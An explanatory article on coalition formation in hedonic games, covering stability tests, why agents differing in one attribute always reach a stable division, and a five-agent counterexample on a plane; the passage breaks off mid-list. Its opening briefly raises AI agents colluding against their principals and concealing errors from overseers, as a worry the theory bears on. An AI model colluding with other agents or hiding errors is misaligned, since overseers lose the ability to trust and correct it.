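# Stability of coalitions among AI agents with preferences over several attributes

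## What makes a division of agents into groups stable?

Coalition formation is the part of game theory that deals with how decision-makers, or agents, sort themselves into groups. The agents may be people choosing a neighbourhood, countries choosing an alliance, or programs choosing which other programs to work with. A coalition, or group, is any set of agents that stay or act together. Much of the theory is about whether agents can settle into a division in which none of them would choose to leave their group. Such a division always exists if agents like those who resemble them and differ in only one attribute, but it may not exist if they differ in two attributes and the number of groups is capped.

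This question arises for AI agents in a shared deployment, where several agents run at the same time with access to common tools, files or channels. One worry is collusion, meaning cooperation that the agents' principals (the people or organisations they act for) did not authorise and that harms the principals or others. A group can be stable whether or not it is harmful. For example, a group that divides up a coding job sensibly may be stable, and so may a group that conceals errors from the people in charge.

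### Hedonic games

The usual model is the hedonic game, in which each of a finite set of agents ranks all the groups it could belong to. The ranking may include ties, but it must cover every pair of groups and must not be circular. To "prefer" a group means only to rank it higher. The defining feature, as Aziz and Savani put it in *Hedonic games* (2016), is that an agent cares only about who is in its own group, not how the others arrange themselves. This leaves out a good deal, such as a firm's interest in whether two of its rivals merge.

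An outcome of the game is a partition, which puts every agent in exactly one group. Three agents have five possible partitions: all together, all apart, and the three that pair two agents and leave the third alone.

In 1978 the economist Thomas Schelling worked through examples of people who care about the age, income or race of those they associate with. Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, made each person's utility depend on the goods they consume and the group they belong to, and looked for conditions under which no one has both the incentive and the opportunity to switch groups. Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi (2001), in *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, left out the goods and studied departures by sets of agents acting together. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, did much of the corresponding work on moves by one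 agent at a time.

### Three tests of stability

"Nobody wants to leave" can mean several things, depending on who may move and who may object. Three versions matter most.

- A partition is Nash-stable if no single agent would rather be in another available group, whether or not that group wants it. In the standard model an agent can always leave to be alone.
- A partition is individually stable if no single agent can move to a group it prefers without making a member of that group worse off.
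- A partition is core-stable if no set of agents could leave together, form a group of their own, and all be better off.

The smallest useful case has two agents, a and b. Agent a wants to be with b, and b wants to be alone. There are only two partitions to check.

If a and b are together, the partition is not Nash-stable, individually stable or core-stable, because b would do better alone. Agent b needs nobody's consent to leave, and b by itself counts as a set of agents that does better by leaving. If they are apart, the partition is still not Nash-stable, because a would rather join b. But it is individually stable, because a's arrival would make b worse off. It is also core-stable, because the only new group that could form is the pair, and b would lose by it. If nothing prevents a from joining, a joins, b leaves, and a joins again, without end.

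Every Nash-stable partition is individually stable, because a right of refusal can only remove moves. The two-agent case shows that the reverse is false. Neither Nash stability nor core stability implies the other, as Suksompong notes in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018). In the two-agent case, staying apart is core-stable but not Nash-stable. A group of three agents can be Nash-stable but not core-stable. For example, agents a and b might most like to be a pair but prefer the trio to being alone, while c likes the trio best. No agent would leave by itself, because it would end up alone, so the trio is Nash-stable. But a and b would both gain by leaving together, so the trio is not core-stable.

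Core stability does not imply individual stability either. An agent can break individual stability by moving to a group it prefers, even if that group's members are indifferent to its arrival, but a departing set breaks core stability only if every one of its members strictly gains.

Even a partition that passes all three tests can be fragile. Aziz and Brandl (2012), in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, give an example that amounts to four agents seated around a table. Each likes best to pair with the next agent clockwise, then with the next one anticlockwise, then to be alone, and dislikes every other group. Suppose 1 is paired with 2, and 3 with 4. Agent 2 would rather be with 3, and agent 4 with 1, but 1 and 3 already have their favourite partners. So no agent gains by moving on its own, and no new pair forms. But 2 and 4 would both get their first choice by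 trading places, a move that neither the Nash test nor the core test covers.

The right test of stability depends on the rules for joining a group. Individual stability fits groups like the European Union and NATO, which Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski (2022) give as examples in *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures*, because they admit a new member only if all current members agree. Nash stability fits groups that anyone can join, such as the people in a public square or the agents using an open shared folder. If the group an agent leaves can also block the move, the test is weaker, and every hedonic game has a partition that passes it, according to a 2004 proof by Coralio Ballester that Suksompong cites.

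Some games have no partition that passes any of the three main tests. In an example that Aziz and Savani use, three agents all prefer pairs to being alone and being alone to a trio. Agent 1 prefers 2 to 3, agent 2 prefers 3 to 1, and agent 3 prefers 1 to 2. Whichever pair forms, one of its members would rather be with the agent left out, who would also rather be in a pair than alone. The trio breaks up because each member would rather be alone, and if all three are alone, any two would rather pair up. The example has no attributes and no limit on groups, so the instability comes entirely from the cycle of preferences.

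Sönmez and colleagues give one condition that rules out such circles: within any set of agents, there is some group that all its members rank at least as high as any other group they could form inside that set. A stable division can then be built by forming that group, setting it aside, and repeating with the agents who remain. Members of the first group have nothing to gain by leaving. Members of the second could do better only by joining with someone from the first, who has no reason to leave. The same reasoning applies to each later group, so the division is core-stable. The three-agent example does not meet the condition because the full set of three agents contains no such group.

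Other conditions guarantee one kind of stability but not another. Suppose each agent assigns a value to every other agent and judges a group by the sum of the values it assigns to the other members. Suppose also that any two agents value each other equally. Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that a Nash-stable partition then always exists. A core-stable partition may not exist, according to a result that Suksompong credits to Sönmez and colleagues. A claim that coalitions are "stable" or "unstable" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

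Even when a stable partition exists, agents who move one at a time, each to its own immediate advantage, may cycle through other partitions and never reach it. Brandt and colleagues describe games in which the only stable partition puts all agents in a single group, but agents who act on their own preferences never form that group.

### How attributes enter the picture

With 20 agents, each agent could belong to 524,288 different groups. A ranking of that many groups is too long to write out, so models generate it from a short rule. Attributes, the dimensions on which agents differ and by which they judge one another, can supply such a rule in two different ways.

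In the spatial version, an agent is a point. One attribute puts the agents on a line, two put them on a plane, and each agent likes to be near the others in its group. Milchtaich and Winter (2001), in *Stability and Segregation in Group Formation*, measure an agent's dissatisfaction by its average distance from the other members. If d(i, j) is the distance between agents i and j, and agent i's group G has |G| members, then the dissatisfaction of i is

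$$d_i(G) = \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{j \in G,\, j \neq i} d(i,j)$$

and an agent alone in its group has a dissatisfaction of zero.

Four agents sit on a line at 0, 1, 4 and 10, and each prefers a smaller average distance to the others in its group. They can form only two groups, and they start as {0, 1} and {4, 10}. The agent at 4 wants to move because its average distance would fall from 6 to 3.5, so the partition is not Nash-stable. It is individually stable, because the move would make the agents at 0 and 1 worse off, raising their averages from 1 to 2.5 and 2 respectively. If the agent at 4 moves anyway, the new partition is Nash-stable, because the agent at 10 prefers to stay alone and none of the other three wants to join it.

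Adding a second attribute changes how distance is calculated but not the averaging. Distance is now measured in a straight line, so agents at (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 5 apart. All agents measure distance the same way, so a difference of one unit in the first attribute matters equally to each of them.

The other version drops the common yardstick. Each group has a score on several criteria, and each agent has its own weights for them:

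$$u_i(G) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, s_k(G)$$

where s_k(G) is the score of group G on criterion k and w_ik is the weight that agent i gives to that criterion. Agents can agree on every score and still want different things. Say that working together scores 8 for output and 3 for independence, while working alone scores 2 and 9. Agent a puts a weight of 0.8 on output and 0.2 on independence, which makes company worth 7.0 and solitude 3.4. Agent b has the weights the other way round, and gets 4.0 from company and 7.6 from solitude. That is the two-agent chase again. Distance alone cannot produce it between two agents, because a is exactly as far from b as b is from a, and so both want company or neither does. Weighted criteria thus open a route to instability that has nothing to do with geometry.

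### Four features that decide the answer

Whether a stable partition must exist depends on four modelling choices: the number of attributes, the limit on groups, how an agent sums up a group, and who may move together. People arguing informally about coalitions can easily change one of these choices without noticing.

The number of attributes is the most visible factor in whether a stable division exists. For agents who judge a group by their average distance from its members, Milchtaich and Winter prove that a Nash-stable partition always exists when there is one attribute, and they give a counterexample with two attributes.

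Both results assume that at most m groups can exist at once. There might be only m sites, for example, or m coaches for a set of running groups. Without this limit the average-distance model is trivial, because any agent can reach zero dissatisfaction by forming a group alone. The agent at 4 in the example above would do so if three groups were allowed. Milchtaich and Winter point out that the usual definitions of stability imply that no agent wants to leave and start its own group, whereas in their model agents normally do want to and only the limit prevents them. The "available" groups in the Nash test are therefore the existing ones, plus an empty one if fewer than m groups exist.

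Stability also depends heavily on how agents measure their distance from a group. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (De la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules: the average distance to the other members, the distance to the farthest one, and the share of members beyond some cutoff. In the paper's example, an agent with the value 7 chooses between two groups. The first has an average distance of 1.4 but a member 3 away, while the second has an average distance of 2 and nobody farther away than 2. The agent chooses the first group under the average rule and the second under the maximum rule. Under the cutoff rule, its choice depends on the cutoff. In another variant, agents care about their distance from the group's average. An agent at 5 who joins members at 0 and 10 has an average distance of 5 from them, but its distance from their average is zero.

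Any rule for summing up a group must cover a group of one, whose only member has no one to be compared with. De la Haye and colleagues treat being alone either as carrying no penalty or as the worst possible outcome. In the second case, a single group containing everyone is always Nash-stable, simply because any agent who leaves ends up alone.

Finally, stability depends on which agents may move together. Agents may be able to move only one at a time, to swap groups in pairs, or to leave as a larger set. A swap keeps every group the same size, so it can be possible when single moves are not. In the core test, agents who leave together form a new group. When all m places are taken, agents from several groups may be unable to form a new one, and can then move together only by joining existing groups.

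## Why is a stable division guaranteed when agents differ in one attribute?

A stable division is guaranteed because agents that differ in one attribute can be ordered from lowest to highest. Milchtaich and Winter give each agent i a number c_i, its position on a line, and define the distance between agents i and j as |c_i − c_j|. Under the average-distance rule, at least one partition is then Nash-stable for any positions and any limit m on the number of groups.

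The proof is a procedure that starts from a particular partition, moves one agent at a time, and stops at a stable partition. Every partition along the way is segregating, meaning each group occupies an unbroken stretch of the line.

### The agent at the edge

In a segregating partition, most agents can be ignored. Take a group G and its neighbour to the right, H. Let i be the agent at the right-hand edge of G, and let j be another member of G, a distance g to the left of i. Every member of H lies to the right of both, so i is closer to H than j is by exactly g. Agent i may also be closer than j to the rest of G, but by no more than g. Writing d_i(H) for the dissatisfaction that i would have after joining H,

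$$d_i(G) - d_i(H) \;\ge\; \big(d_j(G) - g\big) - \big(d_j(H) - g\big) \;=\; d_j(G) - d_j(H)$$

The left side is what i gains by moving, and the right side is what j gains. If the edge agent does not want to move to H, nobody in G does. The same holds at the left-hand edge.

Suppose that agents at 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7 start in the groups {0} and {1, 2, 6, 7}. The agent at 1 would cut its dissatisfaction from 4 to 1 by joining the agent at 0, a gain of 3. The agent at 2 would gain only 1.33 from the same move, and the agents at 6 and 7 would become more dissatisfied.

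Groups beyond the neighbouring one are even farther away, so they need no separate check. With 100 agents in four groups, a full test of stability would compare each agent's group with the three others, for a total of 300 comparisons. A segregating partition needs only six, two at each boundary between groups.

This step fails on a plane because a group there generally has no member closer than the others to everyone in the next group. A stable division is also no longer guaranteed.

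### Why the moves must end

The procedure puts the m − 1 lowest agents in groups of their own and everyone else in the last group. At this point nobody wants to move right, because an agent alone has no dissatisfaction and the last group has no neighbour on that side. Agents at the left-hand edges of groups then move left, one at a time, whenever they would gain by it. With the five agents above and two groups, it takes two moves:

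| Groups | Edge agent | Dissatisfaction now | Dissatisfaction after moving left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0}, {1, 2, 6, 7} | 1 | 4 | 1 | moves |
| {0, 1}, {2, 6, 7} | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | moves |
| {0, 1, 2}, {6, 7} | 6 | 1 | 5 | stays |

The partition {0, 1, 2} and {6, 7} is stable. The agent at 2 is the most likely to want to go back to {6, 7}, but that would raise its dissatisfaction from 1.5 to 4.5.

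If a move to the left could make some agent want to move right, the procedure might never end. Milchtaich and Winter rule this out by checking each group that a move affects. Suppose agent x leaves group C for B, the next group to the left, where it becomes the agent at the right-hand edge. Agent x prefers B to C, so it does not want to return, and by the edge argument nobody else in B wants to move to C either. The agent at the right-hand edge of C has lost the groupmate farthest from it, which can only lower its dissatisfaction, so it has no new reason to move right. For agents in the group to the left of B, the new member of B is farther away than all the others, so joining B is no better than before.

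Every move therefore goes left. If the groups are numbered from left to right, each move lowers one agent's group number by one, and no number can fall below 1. With n agents, the moves must end after at most (m − 1)(n − m) steps, which is three in the example. At that point no edge agent wants to go left and no agent wants to go right, so the partition is stable.

The mirror image of the procedure starts with the highest agents alone and moves agents to the right. It also ends at a stable partition, but not always the same one. For agents at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the original procedure ends at {0, 1} and {2, 3, 4}, and the mirror image ends at {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4}. The agent at 2 has a dissatisfaction of 1.5 in both partitions.

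Schelling had already given the argument for two groups in 1978. In *Individual Preference Stability for Clustering*, Ahmadi, Awasthi and colleagues (2022) reached the same condition while studying how to cluster data so that each point is closer on average to its own cluster than to any other. One of their examples is a school that groups students by what they need to learn. They prove that a stable clustering always exists when the points lie on a line, using a method that de la Haye and colleagues identify as a rediscovery of Milchtaich and Winter's (2002). Its running time is proportional to the number of points times the number of clusters. Ahmadi and colleagues also give a slower method that considers the stable partitions in which each group is an unbroken stretch of the line, and picks the one whose group sizes are closest to a set of targets.

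De la Haye and colleagues show that the procedure still guarantees a stable division when agents judge a group by its farthest member, or by the share of members beyond a cutoff, instead of by averaging, provided that being alone carries no penalty. They list the properties that a rule for judging groups must have. A group must look no better to a farther outsider than to a nearer one on the same side. Merging two groups must create a group that is no better than the nearer one and no worse than the farther one. If any member of a group wants to move to a group on one side, the agent at that edge must want to move there too.

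Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a stable partition into two groups also always exists when the agents sit on a tree (a branching network without loops) instead of a straight line, with distance measured along the branches. They conjecture that the same is true for any number of groups.

### Stable partitions can be wasteful

The procedure finds a segregating partition, but other stable partitions may not be segregating. Milchtaich and Winter give an example with eight agents in the groups {0, 5, 5, 5} and {4, 4, 4, 9}. This partition is stable because changing groups would raise any agent's dissatisfaction, from 5 to 5.25 for the agents at 0 and 9 and from 1.67 to 1.75 for the other six.

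Yet if the agents at 0 and 9 traded places, all eight would gain. The groups would be {0, 4, 4, 4} and {5, 5, 5, 9}, with a dissatisfaction of 4 for the agents at 0 and 9 and 1.33 for everyone else. Neither agent can get this result by moving alone, because the group it joins would still contain the other.

A partition is weakly Pareto efficient if no other partition would make everyone better off. The example is not weakly Pareto efficient, but Milchtaich and Winter prove that every stable, segregating partition is. If no two agents share a position, such a partition is also efficient in the stricter sense that no change can help one agent without hurting another. De la Haye and colleagues add that two agents can never both gain by swapping places in a segregating partition, even an unstable one.

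A partition can be stable, segregating and weakly Pareto efficient and still leave some agents more dissatisfied than necessary. In an example adapted from de la Haye and colleagues, eight agents form the stable, segregating groups {0, 0}, {0, 0} and {6, 6, 10, 10}. The agents at 6 and 10 each have a dissatisfaction of 2.67, but they could leave their group only by joining agents at 0, who are much farther away. If the four agents at 0 shared one group, the others could split into {6, 6} and {10, 10}, and no agent would have any dissatisfaction. The first partition is weakly Pareto efficient only because the agents at 0 have nothing to gain from a change.

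The usual measure of such waste is the price of anarchy, the total dissatisfaction in the worst stable partition divided by the lowest possible total. De la Haye and colleagues show that under the average-distance rule, this ratio has no upper limit when three or more groups are allowed. With two groups, the ratio is always finite but can grow at least in proportion to the number of agents.

The partition with the lowest total dissatisfaction is sometimes unstable. In another of their examples, that partition is {1, 1, 1} and {4, 6, 8, 8}, but the agent at 4 prefers the first group, where its dissatisfaction would be 3 instead of 3.33. Its move raises the total from 9.33 to 10 because the agents at 1 lose more than everyone else gains.

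### Comparing oneself with the group's average

Milchtaich and Winter trace the first kind of waste to a feature of the average-distance rule, which ignores whether the other members are to the left or the right. Differences on opposite sides can cancel out in the variant where agents compare themselves with the average position of the other members:

$$d_i(G) = \left|\,\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{j \in G,\, j \neq i} c_j \;-\; c_i\,\right|$$

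Judging a group by its average makes sense when the group acts as a unit. If its members vote on how much to spend, for instance, the average may predict the outcome, and an agent close to the average will mind the decision less. Membership may also signal an agent's position to outsiders. If they assume that each member is like the group's average, an agent that wants to be seen accurately will look for a group whose average is near its own position. In either case, the agent needs to know only the average, not each member's position.

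The wasteful partition into {0, 5, 5, 5} and {4, 4, 4, 9} is unstable under this rule. An agent at 5 is 1.67 from the average of its groupmates but only 0.25 from the average of the other group, so it moves to that group.

Every stable partition in this setting is also segregating. An agent wants to move whenever another group's average is closer to it than its own group's. So if two groups in a stable partition have different averages, the members of the lower group must all be on one side of the midpoint between those averages, and the members of the higher group on the other. This holds for every such pair, so no group can straddle another. Milchtaich and Winter also prove that all these partitions are weakly Pareto efficient.

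For an agent at the edge of its group, all the other members are on the same side, so its average distance from them equals its distance from their average. Only edge agents matter for the stability of a segregating partition, so it is stable under one of the two rules exactly when it is stable under the other. Changing the rule therefore only removes the stable partitions that are not segregating.

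### Reaching a stable partition without an organiser

The procedure in the existence proof chooses who moves and in what order. If agents instead move whenever they see an advantage, they may keep cycling through the same divisions, even when they differ in only one attribute. Milchtaich and Winter give an example with two groups and four agents, at 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 (the third agent can be anywhere between 0 and 0.25).

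One of the agents at 0 starts alone, and the other three form a group. The agent at 0.2 joins the one who is alone, which cuts its dissatisfaction from 0.5 to 0.2. The agent at 1 then follows, because its average distance falls from 1 to 0.9. Now the other agent at 0 is alone and the remaining three are together. If the same two agents move again, all four return to the original division. Both ways of judging a group allow this cycle.

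The cycle rules out a potential function, a number that falls with every move an agent prefers, since a number that keeps falling cannot return to its starting value. De la Haye and colleagues found a longer cycle, with twelve agents and eight moves, that occurs under both the average-distance and the cutoff rules. Moves cannot cycle when agents care only about the farthest member of their group. If everyone's dissatisfaction is listed from largest to smallest, each move lowers the first entry that changes, so the moves must end.

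Whether a cycle occurs depends on the order in which agents move. In the four-agent example, the move by the agent at 0.2 leaves one agent at 0 in a group with the agent at 1. If that agent at 0 moved next, before the agent at 1, the groups would be {0, 0, 0.2} and {1}, which is a stable division.

Milchtaich and Winter turn this observation into a theorem about random moves. In each period, an agent and a group are selected at random, and the agent moves there if it would gain. Every move that is an agent's best available improvement must have at least some fixed positive probability of being selected. If agents compare themselves with the average of the others, this process reaches a stable partition with probability 1, wherever it starts. From any partition, at most 2(m − 1)(n − m) best moves are enough to reach a segregating partition, and at most the same number again to reach a stable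 one. Since such a sequence always has at least some fixed positive probability of occurring, one eventually occurs with probability 1.

The theorem guarantees that the agents eventually reach a stable partition, but it gives no useful estimate of how long that takes. For five agents and two groups, the formula allows a sequence of up to 12 moves. If each of the ten combinations of agent and group is equally likely to be picked each period, the proof guarantees only a one-in-a-trillion chance of completing such a sequence in the next 12 periods. The actual chance of reaching a stable partition in that time will usually be much higher, because many other sequences also lead to one.

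For the original average-distance rule, Milchtaich and Winter could not say whether random moves always reach a stable partition. They proved only that some sequence of at most 2(m − 1)(n − m) moves leads from a segregating start to a stable partition.

### When the guarantee fails on a line

The guarantee covers only agents who move one at a time, so several agents moving together can still break up a stable division. Even when agents move one at a time, the guarantee can fail if they care about group size or have unequal influence.

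In the variant above, an agent ignores its own effect on the group's average. If it takes this effect into account, as an agent that expects to vote might, small groups become more attractive because one newcomer shifts their average further. Milchtaich and Winter call this the self-effect.

The self-effect undermines the edge argument. Suppose one group has agents at −8, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and an agent at 5 is alone. The agents at 0 are closer to the agent at 5, but they are content to stay. The agent at −8 wants to join the agent at 5, because it is 6.67 from its own group's average of −1.33 and would be 6.5 from the new pair's average of −1.5. Checking only the near edge of the group would miss this agent, which is at the far edge.

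Milchtaich and Winter nevertheless proved, by a longer argument, that a stable partition exists with self-effect if there are two groups. For three or more groups, they found neither a proof nor a counterexample. The question still seems to be open. De la Haye and colleagues review later work on similar models, but they consider only rules without self-effect and mention no answer.

If some agents also have more influence than others, even two groups are too many for the guarantee. Each agent j now has a weight w_j, and agent i minimises its distance from the weighted average of the whole group, itself included:

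$$d_i(G) = \left|\,\frac{\sum_{j \in G} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j \in G} w_j} \;-\; c_i\,\right|$$

Milchtaich and Winter's counterexample has four agents, at −2, 1/8, 1 and 5, with weights of 3, 8, 2 and 1. From {−2, 1/8} and {1, 5}, the agents can move as follows:

| Groups | Agent who moves | Distance from average before | Distance from average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| {−2, 1/8}, {1, 5} | 1 | 1.333 | 1.231 |
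| {−2, 1/8, 1}, {5} | −2 | 1.769 | 1.750 |
| {1/8, 1}, {−2, 5} | 1/8 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| {1}, {−2, 1/8, 5} | 5 | 5.000 | 2.667 |

The last move restores the first partition. This cycle alone does not prove that no stable partition exists, because the agents might have reached one by moving in a different order. But there are only seven ways to split four agents into two groups, and the three outside the cycle are also unstable. If the groups are {1/8, 1, 5} and {−2}, the agent at 1/8 joins the agent at −2. If the agent at 1/8 is alone, the agent at −2 joins it. If the groups are {−2, 1} and {1/8, 5}, the agent at 1 joins the other group. A single group of all four is unstable too, because each agent would rather be alone.

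Some of the gains are tiny, such as the fall from 1.769 to 1.750 when the agent at −2 moves. The example proves that unequal influence can prevent stability on a line, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Crowding can also prevent a stable partition. The self-effect amounts to multiplying an agent's distance from the average of the others by 1 − 1/x, where x is the group's size, so the same distance matters more in a large group than in a small one. Milchtaich and Winter show that if the factor is (1 − 1/x)² instead, five agents at −1, 0, 0, 1 and a point between 0 and 1/13 have no stable partition into two groups.

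With other size factors, one stable partition may be worse for every agent than another. In one of the paper's examples, the partition into {0, 3, 3, 4, 4} and {7} is stable, and so is the partition into {0, 3, 3} and {4, 4, 7}, but all six agents prefer the first.

### Other results that rely on a single dimension

Greenberg and Weber (1993), in *Stable Coalition Structures with a Unidimensional Set of Alternatives*, also use a single dimension to study stability, but along it they order the alternatives that a group can choose between, such as levels of public spending. Agents have preferences over these alternatives, and constraints determine which ones each group can achieve. An agent therefore cares about its groupmates only because they affect what the group can do, whereas in Milchtaich and Winter's model it cares about them directly.

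Bogomolnaia and Jackson order the groups by some characteristic, such as size. They assume that each agent has a favourite point in this order and likes a group less the farther it is from that point in either direction. Under these conditions, they prove that an individually stable partition exists. This conclusion is weaker than Milchtaich and Winter's, which is about Nash stability, but neither theorem is a special case of the other. Bogomolnaia and Jackson's result covers preferences unrelated to similarity, while Milchtaich and Winter note that none of their own models satisfies Bogomolnaia and Jackson's conditions.

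## How can a second attribute make every division unstable?

With two attributes, agents are points on a plane, and there may be no division into groups that all of them accept. Milchtaich and Winter prove this with five agents who follow the average-distance rule and can form only two groups.

### Five agents and two groups

The agents are at A (0, 0), B (0, 47), C (55, 62), D (101, 55) and E (74, −34). Plain-text copies of the paper lose the minus sign in E's position, which matters, because with E at (74, 34) the division {A, B} and {C, D, E} would be stable. The correct positions give these distances:

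| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47.00 | 82.88 | 115.00 | 81.44 |
| B | | 57.01 | 101.32 | 109.71 |
| C | | | 46.53 | 97.86 |
| D | | | | 93.01 |

A and B are close together, and so are C and D. E is far from all four, with its nearest neighbour, A, 81.44 away. If a third group were allowed, E could stay alone and the division would be stable. With only two groups, E must join a pair, the pairs must merge, or a pair must split, and in each case some agent has a reason to move.

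Suppose E starts with C and D. The agents then move as follows:

| Division | Agent who moves | Average distance before | Average distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B}, {C, D, E} | C | 72.20 | 69.94 |
| {A, B, C}, {D, E} | D | 93.01 | 87.62 |
| {A, B, C, D}, {E} | A | 81.63 | 81.44 |
| {B, C, D}, {A, E} | B | 79.16 | 78.36 |
| {A, B, E}, {C, D} | E | 95.58 | 95.43 |

C leaves first because E is so far away. That leaves D alone with E, so D follows C. D is 115 from A, so A now does slightly better with E and moves there. B then joins A, its closest neighbour. E is now with A and B, but C and D are slightly closer to it on average, so it moves back to them and the first division returns.

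In the four-agent cycle on a line, a different order of moves led to a stable division. Here the order makes no difference, because in each of the five divisions only one agent wants to move.

Five agents can split into two groups in 15 ways. (Milchtaich and Winter count 30 because they number the groups.) The ten divisions outside the cycle are unstable too, and in each of them at least one agent has a large gain to make:

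| Division | An agent who wants to move | Before | After | Next division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B, C, D, E} | B | 89.35 | 47.00 | {A, B}, {C, D, E} |
| {B}, {A, C, D, E} | A | 93.11 | 47.00 | {A, B}, {C, D, E} |
| {C}, {A, B, D, E} | D | 103.11 | 46.53 | {A, B, E}, {C, D} |
| {D}, {A, B, C, E} | C | 79.25 | 46.53 | {A, B, E}, {C, D} |
| {A, C}, {B, D, E} | B | 105.51 | 52.00 | {A, B, C}, {D, E} |
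| {B, C}, {A, D, E} | A | 98.22 | 64.94 | {A, B, C}, {D, E} |
| {B, D}, {A, C, E} | C | 90.37 | 51.77 | {B, C, D}, {A, E} |
| {B, E}, {A, C, D} | B | 109.71 | 68.44 | {A, B, C, D}, {E} |
| {C, E}, {A, B, D} | C | 97.86 | 62.14 | {A, B, C, D}, {E} |
| {A, D}, {B, C, E} | A | 115.00 | 70.44 | {D}, {A, B, C, E} |

The first nine moves lead directly into the cycle, and the last leads there in two steps. If the agents move at random, as in the theorem about moves on a line, they enter the cycle with probability 1 and never leave it. A single group of all five is also unstable, because any agent could move to the empty group and have no dissatisfaction.

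### What the line has and the plane lacks

On a line, a whole group is content if the agents at its edges are, but on a plane no agents guarantee this for the rest of their group. For example, when the agents are divided into {A, B, E} and {C, D}, B is the closest in its group to C and D, at an average distance of 79.16, but prefers to stay. E is farther from them, at an average of 95.43, but wants to join them.

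The edge argument fails here because B and E lie in different directions from the other group. B and E are 109.71 apart, so if all the agents were on a line with B at the edge, B would be closer than E to C and D by 109.71. On the plane, B is closer by only 16.27 on average. B is also closer than E to B's current groupmates, by 17.22. B's advantage is therefore larger in its current group than in the other one, and E has more to gain than B from the move.

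An edge agent can exist even when the agents are not on a line. On a tree, cutting one branch divides the agents into two groups, and every path between the groups runs through the two agents at the ends of that branch. An agent deeper inside its group is farther from the other group than the agent at the cut is, by exactly the distance between the two of them. Ahmadi and colleagues use this fact to prove their result for two groups on a tree. They start with a cut next to an arbitrarily chosen root. If the agent on the far side of the cut is unhappy, they move the cut to another of that agent's branches, farther from the root. The branches run out, so the procedure must stop at a stable division.

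Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that a stable division exists, for any number of groups, when distances come from a suitable hierarchy. For example, agents might belong to teams, teams to departments and departments to firms, with the distance between two agents depending only on the smallest unit they share. If each level counts for at least twice as much as the level below it, the groups can follow the hierarchy so that no agent has a groupmate farther away than an outsider. These agents differ in three respects, but a difference of firm always outweighs a difference of team. Several attributes therefore do not rule out stability by themselves. Instability can arise when differences in one attribute can offset differences in another, as they do on a plane.

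As on the line, the cycle rules out a potential function. The most natural candidate is the total distance between groupmates. Four of the five moves in the cycle lower this total, but D's move raises it by about 170. D leaves one groupmate at a distance of 93.01 to join three at an average distance of 87.62. This lowers D's average distance but raises the sum of its distances, so D would not make the move if agents added up their distances instead of averaging them.

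The example therefore needs averaging as much as it needs the second attribute. If each agent cared only about the farthest member of its group, {A, B, C} and {D, E} would be stable. C, for example, would stay because the farthest member of its own group, A, is 82.88 away, while the farthest member of the other group, E, is 97.86 away. Mosenzon and Vakilian (2024), in *Scalable Algorithms for Individual Preference Stable Clustering*, prove that a stable division always exists under this rule, for any number of groups and any distances that obey the triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour). Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Constant Approximation for Individual Preference Stable Clustering*, prove the same for agents who care only about the nearest member.

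### A near miss

Some of the gains that keep the five agents moving are very small. A's move reduces its dissatisfaction by 0.23%, and E's by only 0.15%. If agents ignored gains of less than 0.2%, E would stay where it was, and the division into {A, B, E} and {C, D} would be stable. A small penalty for moving would have the same effect. So agents can be close to a stable division even when none exists.

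Small changes in the agents' positions, or in how they count the second attribute, can also restore stability. If E's first attribute is 73.8 instead of 74, E prefers to stay with A and B, and the same division is stable. If all the agents instead count differences in the second attribute at 90% of their size, C prefers to stay with D and E (67.45 against 67.49), and the division into {A, B} and {C, D, E} is stable.

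The example still holds if the agents' positions change slightly. The smallest gain from any move in the two tables is 0.14. If each agent shifts by up to 0.03 in any direction, no gain can change by more than 0.12, so every division remains unstable. Agents placed at random in this part of the plane would therefore have some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of having no stable division.

The example extends to more than two attributes, since adding a third attribute on which all five agents agree leaves the distances between them unchanged. However, a second attribute may vary too little to matter. If every agent on a line strictly prefers its own group to the alternatives, small enough differences in a second attribute will not change those preferences.

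### The same test in clustering

The clustering problem that Ahmadi and colleagues studied uses the same test of stability, and it began as an attempt to sort data about people fairly. In *A Notion of Individual Fairness for Clustering*, Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern (2020) imagine a company that sorts its customers into clusters and sends everyone in a cluster the same coupons. A customer who is unlike the rest of their cluster may get coupons worth less to them than another cluster's. They therefore call a clustering individually fair if every person in it passes the test.

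The number of clusters replaces the limit on groups. In a 2022 paper (Ahmadi et al.), the same three researchers and four others renamed the property "individual preference stability" and pointed out that a clustering with this property is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each person chooses a cluster. Data points do not choose anything, but the inequalities are the same, so a theorem about one problem also holds for the other.

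Both papers include an example of four points on a plane that have no stable division into two clusters. Pairing the first point with the fourth is unstable because the first is 0.71 from the fourth but only 0.68 on average from the other two. Leaving the first point alone is unstable because the fourth is 0.71 from it but 0.715 on average from the other two. The remaining divisions are also unstable.

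No smaller example is possible. With three agents and two groups, the two agents closest together can form a pair and leave the third alone. This division is stable because neither agent in the pair can do better by joining the third, and the third has no dissatisfaction.

### Why it is hard to tell whether a stable division exists

Checking every division is easy with five agents, but 20 agents can split into two groups in 524,287 ways, and 50 agents in about 563 trillion. The difficulty comes from the number of divisions to search, since testing any one of them takes very little time.

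Kleindessner and colleagues proved that deciding whether a stable division exists is NP-hard, even for two groups and distances that obey the triangle inequality. Ahmadi and colleagues give the same theorem. There is probably no efficient method that works in every case, because such a method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of agents. The puzzle has n variables, each of which is true or false, and n clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. The proof creates one agent for each clause, two for each variable (one for "true" and one for "false") and four extra agents, for a total of 3n + 4. It then sets the distances so that any stable division into two groups must have the following features:

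- The two agents for each variable are in different groups, because they are extremely far apart.
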